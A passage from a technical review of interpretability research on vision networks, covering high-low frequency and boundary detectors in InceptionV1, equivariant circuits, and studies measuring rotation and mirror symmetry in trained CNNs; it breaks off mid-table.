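### Tuning curves for the two factors

Feature visualization of the HF-factor, with the weighted sum of its channels treated as a single unit, produces a generic fine pattern, while the LF-factor's visualization is a generic smooth one. But the factors might respond most strongly to particular fine or smooth patterns rather than to high or low frequency in general, so Schubert and colleagues also measured their tuning curves.

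Neither factor detects borders, so each synthetic image this time had a single frequency throughout. The researchers rotated the pattern and varied its wavelength from the full width of the image down to a tenth of it. Both factors' responses changed with wavelength but were mostly unaffected by rotation. Averaged over all angles, the HF-factor responded strongly to high frequencies and the LF-factor to low ones.

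This matters for the invariant→equivariant hypothesis, which requires the inputs to be unoriented as well as shared. The evidence that they are unoriented is good but not perfect. The researchers built their test patterns from two cosine waves at right angles, and these patterns change somewhat when rotated, so the test cannot distinguish a small orientation preference in the factors from the change in the images.

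The HF-factor also responds slightly to bright greens and magentas, as do some of its units, such as conv2d2 123. This could explain why the fine side of the detectors' visualizations contains only those colours.

### A border in numbers

The factors simplify the detector's arithmetic by reducing the 192 channels at each position in the window to two numbers, the responses of the HF-factor and the LF-factor. The detector multiplies each number by the matching weight in the layout and adds up the results.

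Suppose a detector covers three positions on each side of a possible border, leaving aside any that straddle it. The HF-factor responds with 1 where the image has fine texture and 0 where it is smooth, and the LF-factor does the opposite. The HF-factor's weights are +1 on the left and −1 on the right, and the LF-factor's weights have the opposite signs. The table shows what each side contributes, and its last column gives the total after removing all the negative weights.

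| Image | HF, left | HF, right | LF, left | LF, right | Score | Score without inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine left, smooth right | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Smooth left, fine right | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Fine everywhere | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Smooth everywhere | 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

With both excitatory and inhibitory weights, only the preferred border produces a positive score. Its mirror image scores −6, which the ReLU turns into 0. Without inhibition, the detector would respond to any uniform texture half as strongly as to its preferred border.

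A negative bias of −3 could also remove the response to uniform textures, but it would only work at one level of contrast. If the contrast doubled and the HF-factor responded with 2 instead of 1, a uniform fine texture would score 6 before the bias and 3 after it, the same score as the preferred border at normal contrast. With inhibition, the two sides of a uniform texture cancel at any contrast.

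The example also explains the preference for one orientation. In the real 3 × 3 window, the three left-hand positions form the left column and the three right-hand positions the right column. A horizontal border between fine and smooth texture puts the same mixture in both columns, so their contributions cancel and the score is 0. Rotating the layout by 90° gives a detector with the same inputs that responds to the horizontal border and not to the vertical one.

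The detector tolerates small shifts. If the border moves one position to the right, fine texture covers four positions and smooth texture two, and the score falls from 6 to 4. A second step lowers it to 2. The score therefore depends on the border's position, but a border in the right place with less contrast could also produce a weak response.

Real weights resemble 1, 2, 1 along each column instead of being equal, and the two factors are not perfectly symmetric. Small differences between the two sides would leave some response to uniform textures, though far less than in the last column of the table.

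### An exception and a bottleneck

Some conv2d2 units do not fit the division into fine and smooth. Unit 181, for example, already responds to a contrast between two textures, which is the sort of input that the equivariant→equivariant hypothesis requires. If the detectors used it that way, its weights to mixed3a 70 should form a positive stripe down the middle. Instead, the weights look like those of an ordinary member of the HF-factor, positive on one side and negative on the other, with perhaps a slight positive shift overall. Schubert and colleagues suggest that unit 181 may simply respond more strongly to high frequencies, despite its spatial structure.

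That reading is reasonable, and the weights could have shown the predicted stripe. But the study describes this check for only one unit and one detector, and conv2d2 has a few other units that respond to different textures on their two sides. Some of the detectors could still inherit a little of their orientation from those units.

The layer conv2d2 connects to these detectors through two convolutions. A 1 × 1 convolution first reduces its 192 channels to a smaller set, called a bottleneck, and a 3 × 3 convolution then combines the bottleneck's channels across positions. The researchers multiplied the two sets of weights together. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, call the product expanded weights and recommend it because bottleneck channels are often hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that the multiplication ignores a ReLU between the two convolutions.

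The bottleneck could make the two factors look cleaner than they are. It mixes channels at a single position before arranging the mixtures in space, which is very similar to what the factorization does. Schubert and colleagues raise this possibility and answer that similar factors appear in other networks without such a bottleneck. The problem is also limited because the bottleneck has 96 channels in InceptionV1's published design, so it could have carried many more than two independent mixtures.

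### Boundary detectors in mixed3b

The high-low frequency detectors feed into mixed3b, where they contribute to units that detect bumps and divots, lines and curves, and at least one texture. They are used mainly in boundary detectors. Schubert and colleagues ranked the units of mixed3b by the strength of their weights from all fifteen detectors (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), and eight of the top twenty detect some kind of boundary.

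The researchers call boundary detection by far the main use of the detectors. It is the most common single use among the twenty units counted, but twelve of them do something else. Of those twelve, unit 365 responds to hourglass shapes. Unit 276 responds to one texture in the centre and a different one around it, and also depends heavily on other kinds of input.

An object boundary detector responds where an object meets another object or the background. It combines several kinds of evidence, including colour contrast, and some of its strongest weights come from ordinary edge detectors. Unit 345, which detects vertical boundaries, has inputs from edges, colour contrasts, the ends of lines and high-low frequency detectors. A watermark that activates a high-low frequency detector may not produce a strong response in a boundary detector if the other evidence is missing.

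When detecting a boundary, it usually doesn't matter which side is sharp. A bird in focus may be to the left or right of a blurred tree. Along a vertical line in its window, unit 345 has strong positive weights from detectors that respond to fine texture on the left and from those that respond to it on the right. In four boundary detectors that the study examines, the weights from detectors with the same orientation but opposite polarity are very similar.

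We can follow this step with the scores from the example above. Let s be the score of a detector for fine texture on the left. A partner with all its signs flipped has the score −s. After ReLU, a boundary detector that adds the two responses receives

ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s) = |s|.

A border scores 6 in either direction, and a uniform texture scores 0. The boundary detector is therefore invariant to swapping the two sides, but it still responds to borders at a particular angle. The complex Gabor units in conv2d1 use the same formula to discard the polarity of light and dark edges.

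Negative weights from the detectors are also useful, because a change of frequency where an object should be continuous is evidence against the object. Unit 314, which detects double boundaries, has positive weights where the object should have a boundary at a particular angle and negative weights where a boundary would interrupt the object. Here too, the weights depend on a detector's angle but hardly on its polarity.

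Beyond mixed3b, the detectors continue to contribute indirectly to object shapes in mixed4a and later layers.

### Where the linear approximation fails

Boundary detectors show the limits of reading weights across more than one layer. The Circuits researchers usually connected non-adjacent layers by ignoring the ReLUs, or replacing them with a linear function, and multiplying the weights. Schubert and colleagues did this for the factorization with conv2d1. They concede that it is not a great approximation of the network's behaviour but consider it a reasonable guide to the effect an earlier unit would have if active.

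The approximation is misleading for unit 345 because, without the ReLUs, the two opposite scores add up to s − s = 0 instead of |s|. *Visualizing Weights* demonstrates this with conv2d2 89, which strongly influences the high-low frequency detectors on both sides. Fine texture can excite the boundary detector in one context and inhibit it in another. The approximation averages these two effects, so the expanded weights from conv2d2 89 to unit 345 nearly vanish, as if fine texture had no effect.

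Voss and colleagues list some possible remedies. One could look for the strongest excitation that an earlier unit can produce under any conditions, calculate the influence separately for each photograph, or factorize those influences over many photographs to find the main cases. They leave these methods for later work.

This error is less likely to affect the factors, because a high-low frequency detector does not add up two opposite cases, so large effects are less likely to cancel on the way from conv2d2. The factorization with conv2d1, which crosses an additional layer, also found one high-frequency and one low-frequency group. But neither point shows how accurate the approximation is for real photographs, where bottleneck units may fall below zero and the max pooling between conv2d2 and mixed3a passes on only the strongest responses.

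*Visualizing Weights* mentions a further drawback of factorization. ReLU acts on single units, not on weighted groups of them, so a description in terms of factors no longer matches the operations the network performs. Each unit also has many small weights that researchers rarely examine, and Voss and colleagues say they do not know how much those weights matter.

### Counterparts in other networks

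In March 2020, Olah and colleagues showed high-low frequency detectors from AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50 alongside those of InceptionV1, but called their evidence for shared features across networks anecdotal. The later study gives more detail. In the table, a layer's depth is its position in the sequence of layers divided by the total number of layers.

| Network | Layer with the detectors | Depth |
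|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | about 33% |
| AlexNet | Conv2D_2 | about 29% |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | about 33% |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | about 29% |

Each example is a single unit, not a combination the researchers assembled to resemble InceptionV1's detectors. The preferred angles vary between networks, but Schubert and colleagues report that each network's family of detectors covers the full circle. They also found three candidates in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places instead of objects, with the fine texture at the top, at the bottom or on one side.

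The percentages make the agreement in depth look more precise than it is, because AlexNet has so few layers that neighbouring ones are more than ten percentage points apart. Still, it makes sense that the detectors don't appear in the first layer, which has no texture units as inputs, or near the end, where the network distinguishes whole objects.

Similar-looking units could be wired differently in different networks, so the researchers repeated the factorization for AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. In each, they found one high-frequency factor and one low-frequency factor with nearly symmetric layouts. This is stronger evidence than the visualizations alone, and the researchers also use it to address the concern about InceptionV1's bottleneck.

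All these networks learned from large collections of photographs, though, and most learned from ImageNet. Schubert and colleagues expect networks trained on most practical datasets to contain the detectors, but acknowledge that an artificial dataset might not produce them. Neuroscientists suggested to Olah and colleagues that brains might contain something similar, and in 2026 Ding and colleagues reported a partial counterpart in mice.

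### The probe study of 2023

Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, looked for the same feature using probes rather than by examining individual weights. A probe is a simple linear classifier trained on the responses of one layer while the rest of the network stays fixed. If it can separate photographs that contain a concept from those that don't, the layer represents the concept in an accessible form.

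To collect examples, they selected the 0.001% of ImageNet photographs that most strongly activated InceptionV1's own detectors and added an equal number of random photographs. This gave them 362 images for training the probes and 20 for testing. They trained the probes on several layers of ResNet-18 networks, which had been trained on a tenth of ImageNet and correctly classified about 45% of test photographs.

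The probes were more accurate in the middle layers than in the earliest and latest ones, with the highest average accuracy in layer3, the third of the network's four main blocks. By comparison, the accuracy of probes trained to recognise snakes rose steadily with depth. This difference is plausible because telling kinds of snake apart is part of the network's task, whereas detecting a border between frequencies is only an intermediate step.

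Konz and colleagues describe their result as consistent with the study of InceptionV1, but the match is only rough. The third block of a ResNet-18 ends at the thirteenth of its eighteen layers, or 72% of the way through, compared with 29–33% for the detectors in other networks. This may be because a probe can use any information that helps it recognise the chosen photographs, including responses that later layers build from the detectors, so it can work best at a later layer than the one where the feature first appears.

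Probes might also detect boundaries in general instead of differences in frequency. To test this, Konz and colleagues trained new probes to separate the high-low photographs from photographs that strongly activated 57 boundary or curve detectors in a later layer of InceptionV1. These probes were right about 75% to 90% of the time, so the layers distinguish the two concepts to some extent. The probes did best in layer2, which ends halfway through the network. But with only 20 test images, one image changes a probe's accuracy by five percentage points, so small differences between layers mean little, even averaged over several networks.

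The researchers also estimated which training photographs contributed most to the concept. These included pomegranate seeds on a flat background and fur in front of a smooth one. When they retrained the networks without the 10,000 highest-ranking photographs, the probes' accuracy in layer3 did not change. That suggests the feature does not depend on a few special examples, which would help to explain why such different networks learn it. But the test set was small, so the researchers could have missed a modest decline.

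Probes that could use only a few channels performed much worse than unrestricted ones. This is consistent with the finding that single units detect high-low borders, because the photographs contained borders at many angles and each detector responds to only some of them.

### The experiment nobody reported

Olah and colleagues said that all seven of their tests for curve detectors could apply to high-low frequency detectors. The 2021 study omits two of them: rotating real photographs to see whether one detector takes over from another, and rebuilding the detectors by hand. Olah and colleagues also wrote that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. The 2021 study includes no ablation, an experiment in which researchers switch off part of a network and measure the effect.

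For the step from conv2d2 to mixed3a, this gap is less serious than it would be in a study of the brain, because the weights are the calculation itself, not just a correlate of it, and changing the frequencies in the synthetic images changes the response. The largest weights alone still don't establish whether the HF-factor and the LF-factor are enough to reproduce a detector's response to ordinary photographs, or whether the many small weights together have an important effect.

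Researchers had methods that could test this account. *Curve Circuits* (2021), published three days after the study of high-low frequency detectors, describes curve detectors with handwritten weights. These detectors respond approximately as InceptionV1's own curve detectors do over a range of sizes and angles. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) presents a way to prune a network to the connections that one chosen feature needs. The account would be much better supported if pruning for a high-low frequency detector left mainly the units in the two factors.

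The border example suggests simpler experiments. Setting a detector's negative weights to zero should make it respond to uniform textures, both fine and smooth. Replacing all its weights with the two-factor approximation should leave its tuning curve almost unchanged. If someone switched off every detector with fine texture on the left, unit 345 in mixed3b should still respond to a sharp bird to the right of a blurred tree, but more weakly when the bird is to the left of the tree.

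## Circuits that create, carry and remove equivariance, 2020–2021

High-low frequency detectors are one of many families in InceptionV1 whose members detect the same pattern at different angles. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (December 2020), Olah and colleagues proposed that trained networks commonly learn such families of transformed copies, and that the weights connecting the families have matching symmetries. They found at least some of this structure in every network they studied that was trained on natural images.

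If they are right, a researcher who works out how one curve detector gets its inputs can reuse the explanation for the rest of the family by changing the angles. Weight sharing already saves researchers this kind of work across positions. A brain needs tens of thousands of cells to detect one feature everywhere in the visual field, whereas a convolutional network needs one unit.

### Transformed copies and the group definition

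The ten curve detectors in mixed3b roughly satisfy f(gx) = g f(x) if g rotates the image by 36° and moves each response one place along the list of ten. Applying g ten times returns both the image and the list to their original state, so one can combine and undo the rotations, as a group requires.

Some families of rotated detectors repeat before a full turn. A line detector's pattern looks the same after half a turn, and the crossed strokes of a hatch texture look the same after a quarter turn. In colour-contrast units, moving both colours halfway around the colour wheel turns a blue-yellow border into a yellow-blue one, as does rotating the image by half a turn. The sixteen combinations of four hues and four angles therefore describe only eight different units.

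Olah and colleagues also use "equivariance" for families that do not satisfy the definition. Some families, such as the ten curve detectors, have gaps in the orientations they cover. When an image rotates to a missing angle, no unit is tuned to the new orientation, so reordering the responses cannot reproduce the change. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* later filled the gaps in the curve family with features from a sparse autoencoder.

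In other families, the transformations don't form a group. InceptionV1 has short-snout and long-snout versions of one dog-head feature, and human and dog versions of another feature. No simple operation on the pixels turns a human into a dog, and no unit corresponds to lengthening a long snout again. Circle detectors come in many sizes, but the small ones are mostly in early layers and the large ones in later layers, so enlarging the image doesn't just reorder the responses within one layer. For these families, "equivariance" means that the units resemble one another in a systematic way, which is a weaker claim than the formula.

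A layer can also be equivariant without a separate copy of a filter for each transformation. The quadrature pair in the energy model has two responses, cos φ and sin φ. Sliding the grating moves the point (cos φ, sin φ) around a circle, so two filters are enough for every phase.

ReLU breaks this arrangement. At a phase of 180° the two responses are −1 and 0, and at 225° they are both −0.71, so ReLU turns both pairs into 0, 0. If we slide each grating by another quarter cycle, the first pair is still 0, 0 but the second becomes 0.71, 0. No g acting on the responses can predict this change, because the same responses led to different ones. Adding two units that respond to −cos φ and −sin φ solves the problem, because a quarter-cycle shift then moves each response to another unit.

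*Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (Bökman and Kahl, 2023) generalizes this result. Suppose that applying an invertible matrix A before ReLU always has the same effect as applying an invertible matrix B after it. Then A and B must be equal, and they can only reorder the units and multiply their responses by positive numbers. A ReLU layer that is equivariant in this linear sense therefore needs units that exchange responses, apart from units that the transformation leaves unchanged.

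This explains why equivariance in InceptionV1 appears as separate copies, but it doesn't prove that the copies must be there. A network with zeros for all its final weights gives the same output for every image, whatever its first layer detects. Bökman and Kahl also describe a more realistic exception, in which every photograph contains an important feature at several angles, so a small network can classify the photographs correctly by detecting the feature at only one angle.

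### Rotation tests on the curve detectors

The curve detectors in mixed3b are the best-tested family. They respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues rotated photographs that activated one detector. As the photographs turned, that detector's response gradually faded and the detector for the next orientation began to respond. Each response formed a roughly bell-shaped peak around the detector's preferred angle.

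Photographs contain much besides curves, so the Circuits researchers also drew artificial curves at many angles and radii. The detectors' responses to these drawings reached up to 24 standard deviations above their average response to ImageNet images. Changes in colour or brightness had little effect. The detectors responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and somewhat to straight edges at the right angle.

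That tolerance suggested a simpler explanation, that the units detect any shape with an edge at the right orientation. To test this, the researchers drew sharp corners and rounded them step by step. The strongest responses rose as the corners became rounder, so the units prefer curves.

One researcher also sorted more than 800 image crops by hand, without seeing how strongly each had activated unit 379. The crops that activated it strongly were nearly all curves at about the right angle. But the unit responds in about 11% of cases, mostly weakly, and many of the weak cases did not look like curves. When the researchers weighted each case by its contribution to the unit's average response, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of that response. They attributed part of the remainder to faint curves he had missed. The label "curve detector" is therefore most reliable when the unit responds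 strongly.

In these tests, tiny changes in the angle or curvature of a drawing sometimes changed a response by several standard deviations, so the equivariance is only approximate, even between neighbouring angles. The tests also measured only responses. Two detectors could respond in matching ways even if their inputs differed, so the claim about symmetric weights needs separate evidence.

### One rule for three kinds of circuit

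Group convolutions impose the rule W(a→b) = W(T(a)→T(b)), where T turns a unit into its rotated copy. Olah and colleagues argue that ordinary training produces weights that follow it approximately. In a convolution, the weights between two units form a small grid, and the grid has to turn too. If p is a position in the grid and R rotates positions around its centre, the full rule is

W(a→b, p) = W(T(a)→T(b), Rp).

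An unoriented unit is its own rotated copy, so T leaves it unchanged. The table shows what the rule requires in each case.

| Input units | Output units | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unoriented | One for each angle | One grid, turned for each output |
| One for each angle | Unoriented | One grid, turned for each input |
| One for each angle | One for each angle | One grid for each angle between input and output, turned with the pair |
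| Unoriented | Unoriented | A grid that looks the same after turning |

The last row describes a round kernel, such as one with an excitatory centre and an inhibitory ring. Olah and colleagues focus on the other three cases, which they call invariant→equivariant, equivariant→invariant and equivariant→equivariant circuits.

### Creating an orientation

The high-low circuit is an invariant→equivariant circuit, and InceptionV1 has others with the same layout. In one of these, one group of units responds to colour in general and another to black and white, and neither response depends much on angle. The colour group excites units in the next layer from one side of the window, and the black-and-white group excites them from the other. The reverse arrangement inhibits them. These units therefore respond to a border at a particular angle between a coloured area and a grey one.

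The network can detect the absence of colour through inhibition. Almost all the large weights into a black-and-white unit in mixed3a are negative and come from colour units, so any strong colour suppresses the unit.

The same design works for mirror images. InceptionV1 has a pair of units that respond to a human beside an animal, one with the human on the left and one with the human on the right. Human detectors excite each unit on the side where the human should be and inhibit it on the other side. Other units, mainly dog detectors, do the reverse. Reflecting one unit's grid left to right gives its partner's grid.

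### Removing an orientation

An equivariant→invariant circuit reverses the roles of the inputs and outputs. In Olah and colleagues' main example, the inputs are colour-contrast units, each of which responds to a border between green and purple at a different angle. Together they excite a centre-surround unit, which responds to a green spot surrounded by purple.

The geometry determines the weights. At the right-hand edge of a green spot, green is on the left of the border and purple is on the right. A unit that detects this arrangement should therefore excite the centre-surround unit when it responds to the right of the centre. If it responds to the left of the centre, purple is on the inside, which is evidence against a green spot.

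| Where the colour-contrast unit prefers green | Position of positive weights | Position of negative weights |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Right of centre | Left of centre |
| Right | Left of centre | Right of centre |
| Above | Below centre | Above centre |
| Below | Above centre | Below centre |

Rotating the image a quarter turn around the centre moves the response of one colour-contrast unit to another unit at another position. The weight there is the same, so the total doesn't change. Swapping the two columns of positions gives a detector for a purple spot surrounded by green.

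Olah and colleagues describe this layout as the transpose of the high-low pattern. The high-low circuit connects one unoriented group to many detectors, with a rotated grid of weights for each detector, while this circuit connects many oriented units to one detector, with a rotated grid for each unit.

The same complex Gabor units can be combined into different unoriented features. A circle detector has positive weights from these units wherever their preferred edges are tangent to a small circle around the centre. Another unit has positive weights wherever the preferred edges lie along lines from the centre, and it responds to lines that spread out from a point.

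Curve detectors feed similar circuits at several sizes. Weights that favour curves bending around the centre produce a circle detector, while weights that favour curves facing away from the centre produce what the researchers call an evolute detector. Small curves build a small circle detector in mixed3a, and larger curves build a larger one in mixed4a in the same general pattern. Medium and large evolute detectors are related in the same way. This repetition is the circuit version of scale equivariance, even though the copies are in different layers.

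Sometimes the network removes an orientation immediately after creating it. One major use of the oriented units that detect borders between colour and grey is to build centre-surround units in the next layer, which respond to a grey centre surrounded by colour or the reverse.

### Carrying an orientation forward

When both the inputs and the outputs have orientations, the weights depend on the angle between them. Olah and colleagues show this with four early curve detectors in mixed3a and four later ones in mixed3b, spaced 90° apart. The weights from an early detector to the later detector with the same orientation are positive along a curve, so a smaller curve that touches this larger one at the same angle, at any point, excites the later detector. The weights from early detectors for the opposite orientation are negative along that curve.

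From one later detector to the next, the preferred inputs change and the grids rotate. If two orientations are similar but not identical, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve where they line up better.

A simplified example leaves out the grids and uses a single weight between each early detector and each later one. Each later detector has a weight of 1 from the early detector with the same orientation, −1 from the opposite one, and 0 from the two at right angles. In this example, a curve at 0° produces early responses of 3, 1, 0 and 1.

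| Step | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early responses | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Later responses before ReLU | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Later responses after ReLU | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Early responses, image turned by 90° | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Later responses before ReLU | 0 | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Later responses after ReLU | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Turning the image shifts both the early and the later responses by one place, so the step between them is equivariant. A unit in the next layer that adds the later responses, each with a weight of 1, receives 3 before and after the turn, so it is invariant to the turn. Without ReLU, it would receive 0 for every image.

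The inhibition also makes the later detectors more selective, because it removes the responses of 1 at the neighbouring angles. It may remove false responses to curves turned by 180° too. The early curve detectors in InceptionV1 respond weakly to such curves, and those in mixed3b do not. If we add one of these false responses to the example, the early responses become 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the later ones 2, 0, 0 and 0. The false response disappears, although the correct one weakens.

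An irregular weight makes the symmetry approximate. Suppose the inhibitory weight into the 90° detector is −0.5 instead of −1. The first image then produces 3, 0.5, 0 and 0, while the turned image still produces 0, 3, 0 and 0. The sum is 3.5 for the first image and 3 for the turned image.

Even perfect weights guarantee invariance only for quarter turns. If the early responses vary smoothly with angle, a 45° turn changes them to about 2.3, 2.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The later responses are then 2.1, 2.1, 0 and 0, which add up to 4.2 rather than 3. With ten such detectors, evenly spaced, the sum would vary by only about 5%.

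Hue works in a similar way. In the colour centre-surround units that Olah and colleagues selected, the earlier unit for a given hue excites the later unit for the same hue, and earlier units for slightly different hues inhibit it. The weights from units for very different hues are close to zero. In earlier layers, units for very different hues inhibit one another. By the later layers, the network already distinguishes those hues, so inhibition mainly separates similar ones.

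A circuit can also carry one property forward while removing another. Colour-contrast units excite line detectors when the colours differ on the two sides of the line, and inhibit them when the colour changes along it. The effect is similar for all hues, so the weights preserve orientation and discard hue.

The researchers tested their account of the curve circuit by writing weights themselves. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of units across five layers. The resulting handwritten detectors, presented in *Curve Circuits*, resembled the trained ones but were less reliable when colours and textures varied. The experiment shows that the proposed method can detect curves, but not that the trained network relies on it alone. Olah and colleagues acknowledged many smaller weights whose role they did not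 understand.

### From rotation to reflection

The common symmetries change with depth. In the first five layers, most features seem to belong to families related by rotation, hue, size or a combination of these. Hue variants of the colour centre-surround units continue into the seventh or even the eighth layer. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less prominent and mirror-image pairs become common. These include detectors for left- and right-facing dog snouts, and for S-shaped curves and their reflections, which no rotation can turn into each other.

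The content of photographs is a likely reason. An edge or a patch of fur can appear at any angle, but a dog's head is usually upright and can face left or right. Lenc and Vedaldi's results for AlexNet fit this explanation, because invariance increased across the layers only for left-right flips. Neither study changed the training photographs to see whether the families changed too.

Cohen and Welling built the same rotations into every convolutional layer, whereas InceptionV1 mostly learned rotated copies of features in early layers and reflected copies in later ones. Olah and colleagues suggest using such observations to choose different symmetries to build into different layers.

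### The dog-head circuit

ImageNet has about a hundred categories of dog, and InceptionV1 uses many units to recognise them. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues follow one group of these units across four layers, from mixed3b to mixed4c. For three layers, one pathway detects heads that face left and a mirrored pathway detects heads that face right. The two pathways inhibit each other, and both then excite units that respond to a dog's head facing either way.

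The researchers call this "unioning over cases", because the network detects the two cases separately before combining them. They were surprised, since a unit could more simply have responded to eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement.

A small calculation shows what the mutual inhibition adds. Let L and R be the evidence for a head that faces left and one that faces right. If each pathway subtracts the evidence for the other, the final unit receives

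ReLU(L − R) + ReLU(R − L) = |L − R|.

| Evidence | L | R | With inhibition | Without inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head facing left | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Head facing right | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Equal support for both poses | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

With inhibition, the unit responds when the evidence favours one pose but not when it supports both equally. Olah and colleagues say the circuit has some of the properties of the logical operation XOR, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Complete cancellation could be a disadvantage, because an image of a dog looking straight at the camera might support both poses equally. InceptionV1 also has more direct connections from detectors for parts of the head to the later head detectors, bypassing the left and right pathways.

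The weights also preserve the arrangement of the parts. A head detector excites a unit for a head with a neck only on the side where the head belongs. In the final step, the regions of excitation for the two poses extend from the centre in different directions, so the snout ends up at the same point in both cases. An equivariant→invariant circuit can therefore align its inputs as it combines them.

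Olah's slides from 2020 describe an experiment that removed the detector for a head and neck facing right. The network then misclassified animals that faced right, as expected from the circuit. This is stronger evidence than the weights alone because it shows an effect on the network's output. But the slides give no error rates, so we can't tell how many of these animals the network misclassified or whether its accuracy on animals facing left changed.

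### Another route to mirror invariance

A network can treat mirror images alike without paired units. In *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2023) found a different mechanism in AlexNet. They wanted to explain why neurons in one face area of the macaque brain respond similarly to left and right profiles but differently to a frontal view.

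The researchers rendered three-dimensional models of objects from nine angles, ranging from one profile to the other. If an object's left and right halves mirror each other, its views at 45° to the left and 45° to the right are mirror images. For each layer, the researchers calculated an index that is high if the responses change with the viewing angle but hardly differ between mirrored views.

The index for faces, chairs, aeroplanes, tools and animals was below 0.1 throughout the convolutional layers, then jumped above 0.6 in the first fully connected layer, where each unit receives input from the whole image. It stayed low for fruit and flowers, which had no clear plane of symmetry. An untrained AlexNet showed no comparable jump, so the effect depends on training.

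The weights into the fully connected layer could have combined left-facing and right-facing channels, as in the dog-head circuit. To test this, Farzmahdi and colleagues replaced the layer with the average of each channel over all positions. The index stayed about the same, so those learned weights were not necessary.

Their proposed explanation is that the last convolutional layer is equivariant to reflection within each channel, so mirroring the image mirrors each channel's map. Averaging over positions then removes the difference. A wheel detector could work this way, because a wheel looks the same in a mirror. A detector for left-facing heads could not, because its response has to pass to a right-facing detector when the image is mirrored, as in the dog-head circuit. The same network could use both mechanisms for different features.

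### The objection that the examples are too tidy

Olah and colleagues chose their clearest examples by hand. They say they selected four evenly spaced curve detectors with clean weights to make the pattern easy to see. They also selected hue units with simple circuits. Other colour units respond to a range of hues, such as yellow to red, and have more complicated weights. In his slides, Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of some 10,000 units in InceptionV1 quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers. The published circuits show that symmetric weights exist, but not how many of the network's weights are symmetric.

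Researchers could also be partly imagining the families. To check, Olah and colleagues loosely modelled another network on InceptionV1 and trained it on ImageNet. They forced half its units to have 16 rotated copies and the other half to be invariant to rotation. If the families in InceptionV1 were real, similar ones should appear in the new network.

In the layer corresponding to mixed3b, the researchers found counterparts of many large families, including detectors for curves, object boundaries, sharp bumps and fur that parts in a particular direction. The architecture guaranteed rotated copies of whatever features the network learned, but it didn't specify that those features would include curves or fur. The result therefore supports the view that the families are real and that their features are useful at many angles.

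The experiment is weaker evidence about symmetric weights, because the architecture forced the new network to have them. The researchers matched the families by eye and do not report how many had no counterpart. They describe the network's accuracy as "abysmal" and explain that they made no effort to tune it. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out that forcing rotational symmetry on every layer also reduced accuracy, since the later layers of InceptionV1 contain fewer rotated copies.

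### A test with every filter

Bökman and Kahl tested all of a network's convolutional filters at once instead of selecting examples, though only for left-right flips. They copied a trained network and mirrored every filter in the copy. They reordered the copy's channels to match the original's as closely as possible, then averaged the two sets of weights.

If every filter is symmetric or has a mirrored twin, and the connections between layers match, the reordered copy is identical to the original and averaging them changes nothing. If the filters don't match, averaging damages the network. The last column of the table shows the accuracy lost as a percentage of the two networks' average accuracy. The averaged networks include a correction to the strength of each channel.

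| Network and images | Training | Accuracy | Relative loss after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | Without added flips | 87.9% | 5.0% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | With random flips | 90.1% | 4.0% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | With flips and a penalty for unequal outputs | 89.2% | 0.2% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | With mirrored filters built in | 89.9% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Older standard method | 76.1% | 3.8% |
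| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Newer standard method | 80.3% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Older method with the penalty | 75.4% | 0.5% |

The two ordinary ResNet-50 networks lost 2.9 and 4.4 percentage points when each was averaged with its mirror image. In an earlier study, averaging two separately trained ResNet-50 networks caused a drop of about 20 points, so a trained network is much more similar to its own mirror image than to another network. The penalty on differences between a network's outputs for an image and its reflection almost eliminated the drop. The networks became symmetric layer by layer, although the penalty does not require individual layers to be symmetric.

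VGG11 learned a mixture of symmetric filters and mirrored pairs, so it has the filters required for both mechanisms for treating mirror images alike. Random flips during training reduced the loss only from 5.0% to 4.0%, so most of the match between VGG11 and its reflection does not depend on them. Even without flips, ordinary photographs show objects facing both ways.

These results support Olah and colleagues' general claim with different networks and an objective measure. The channel-matching method sometimes makes mistakes, which probably makes the networks look less symmetric than they are. But the result doesn't extend to four ResNet-50 networks trained without labels, where the loss was between 8% and 17% even though their training encouraged similar responses to flipped images. Bökman and Kahl also did not test rotation, the symmetry behind the curve and high-low families.

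## Measuring invariance and equivariance in whole networks, 2022–2026

The curve detectors are only 10 of the 480 units in mixed3b, so even perfect symmetry among them would be little evidence about the rest of the layer. From 2022, researchers computed scores that cover every unit in a layer and compared these scores across many networks. The scores sometimes disagree, largely because they are based on different assumptions about how g acts on a layer's responses.

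The transformation g is a known rotation or shift of the input, and it should leave a classifier's answer unchanged. In an ordinary trained network, nobody specifies how g should act on the layers in between. Rotating the image might rotate each feature map, move responses from one unit to another, or mix the units less regularly.

### An invariant output from layers that are not invariant

The difficulty appears even in an image with two pixels, a and b, which g swaps. The first layer has two units, which compute a + 2b and b. The output subtracts the second from the first, leaving a + b.

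| Image | a + 2b | b | Output |
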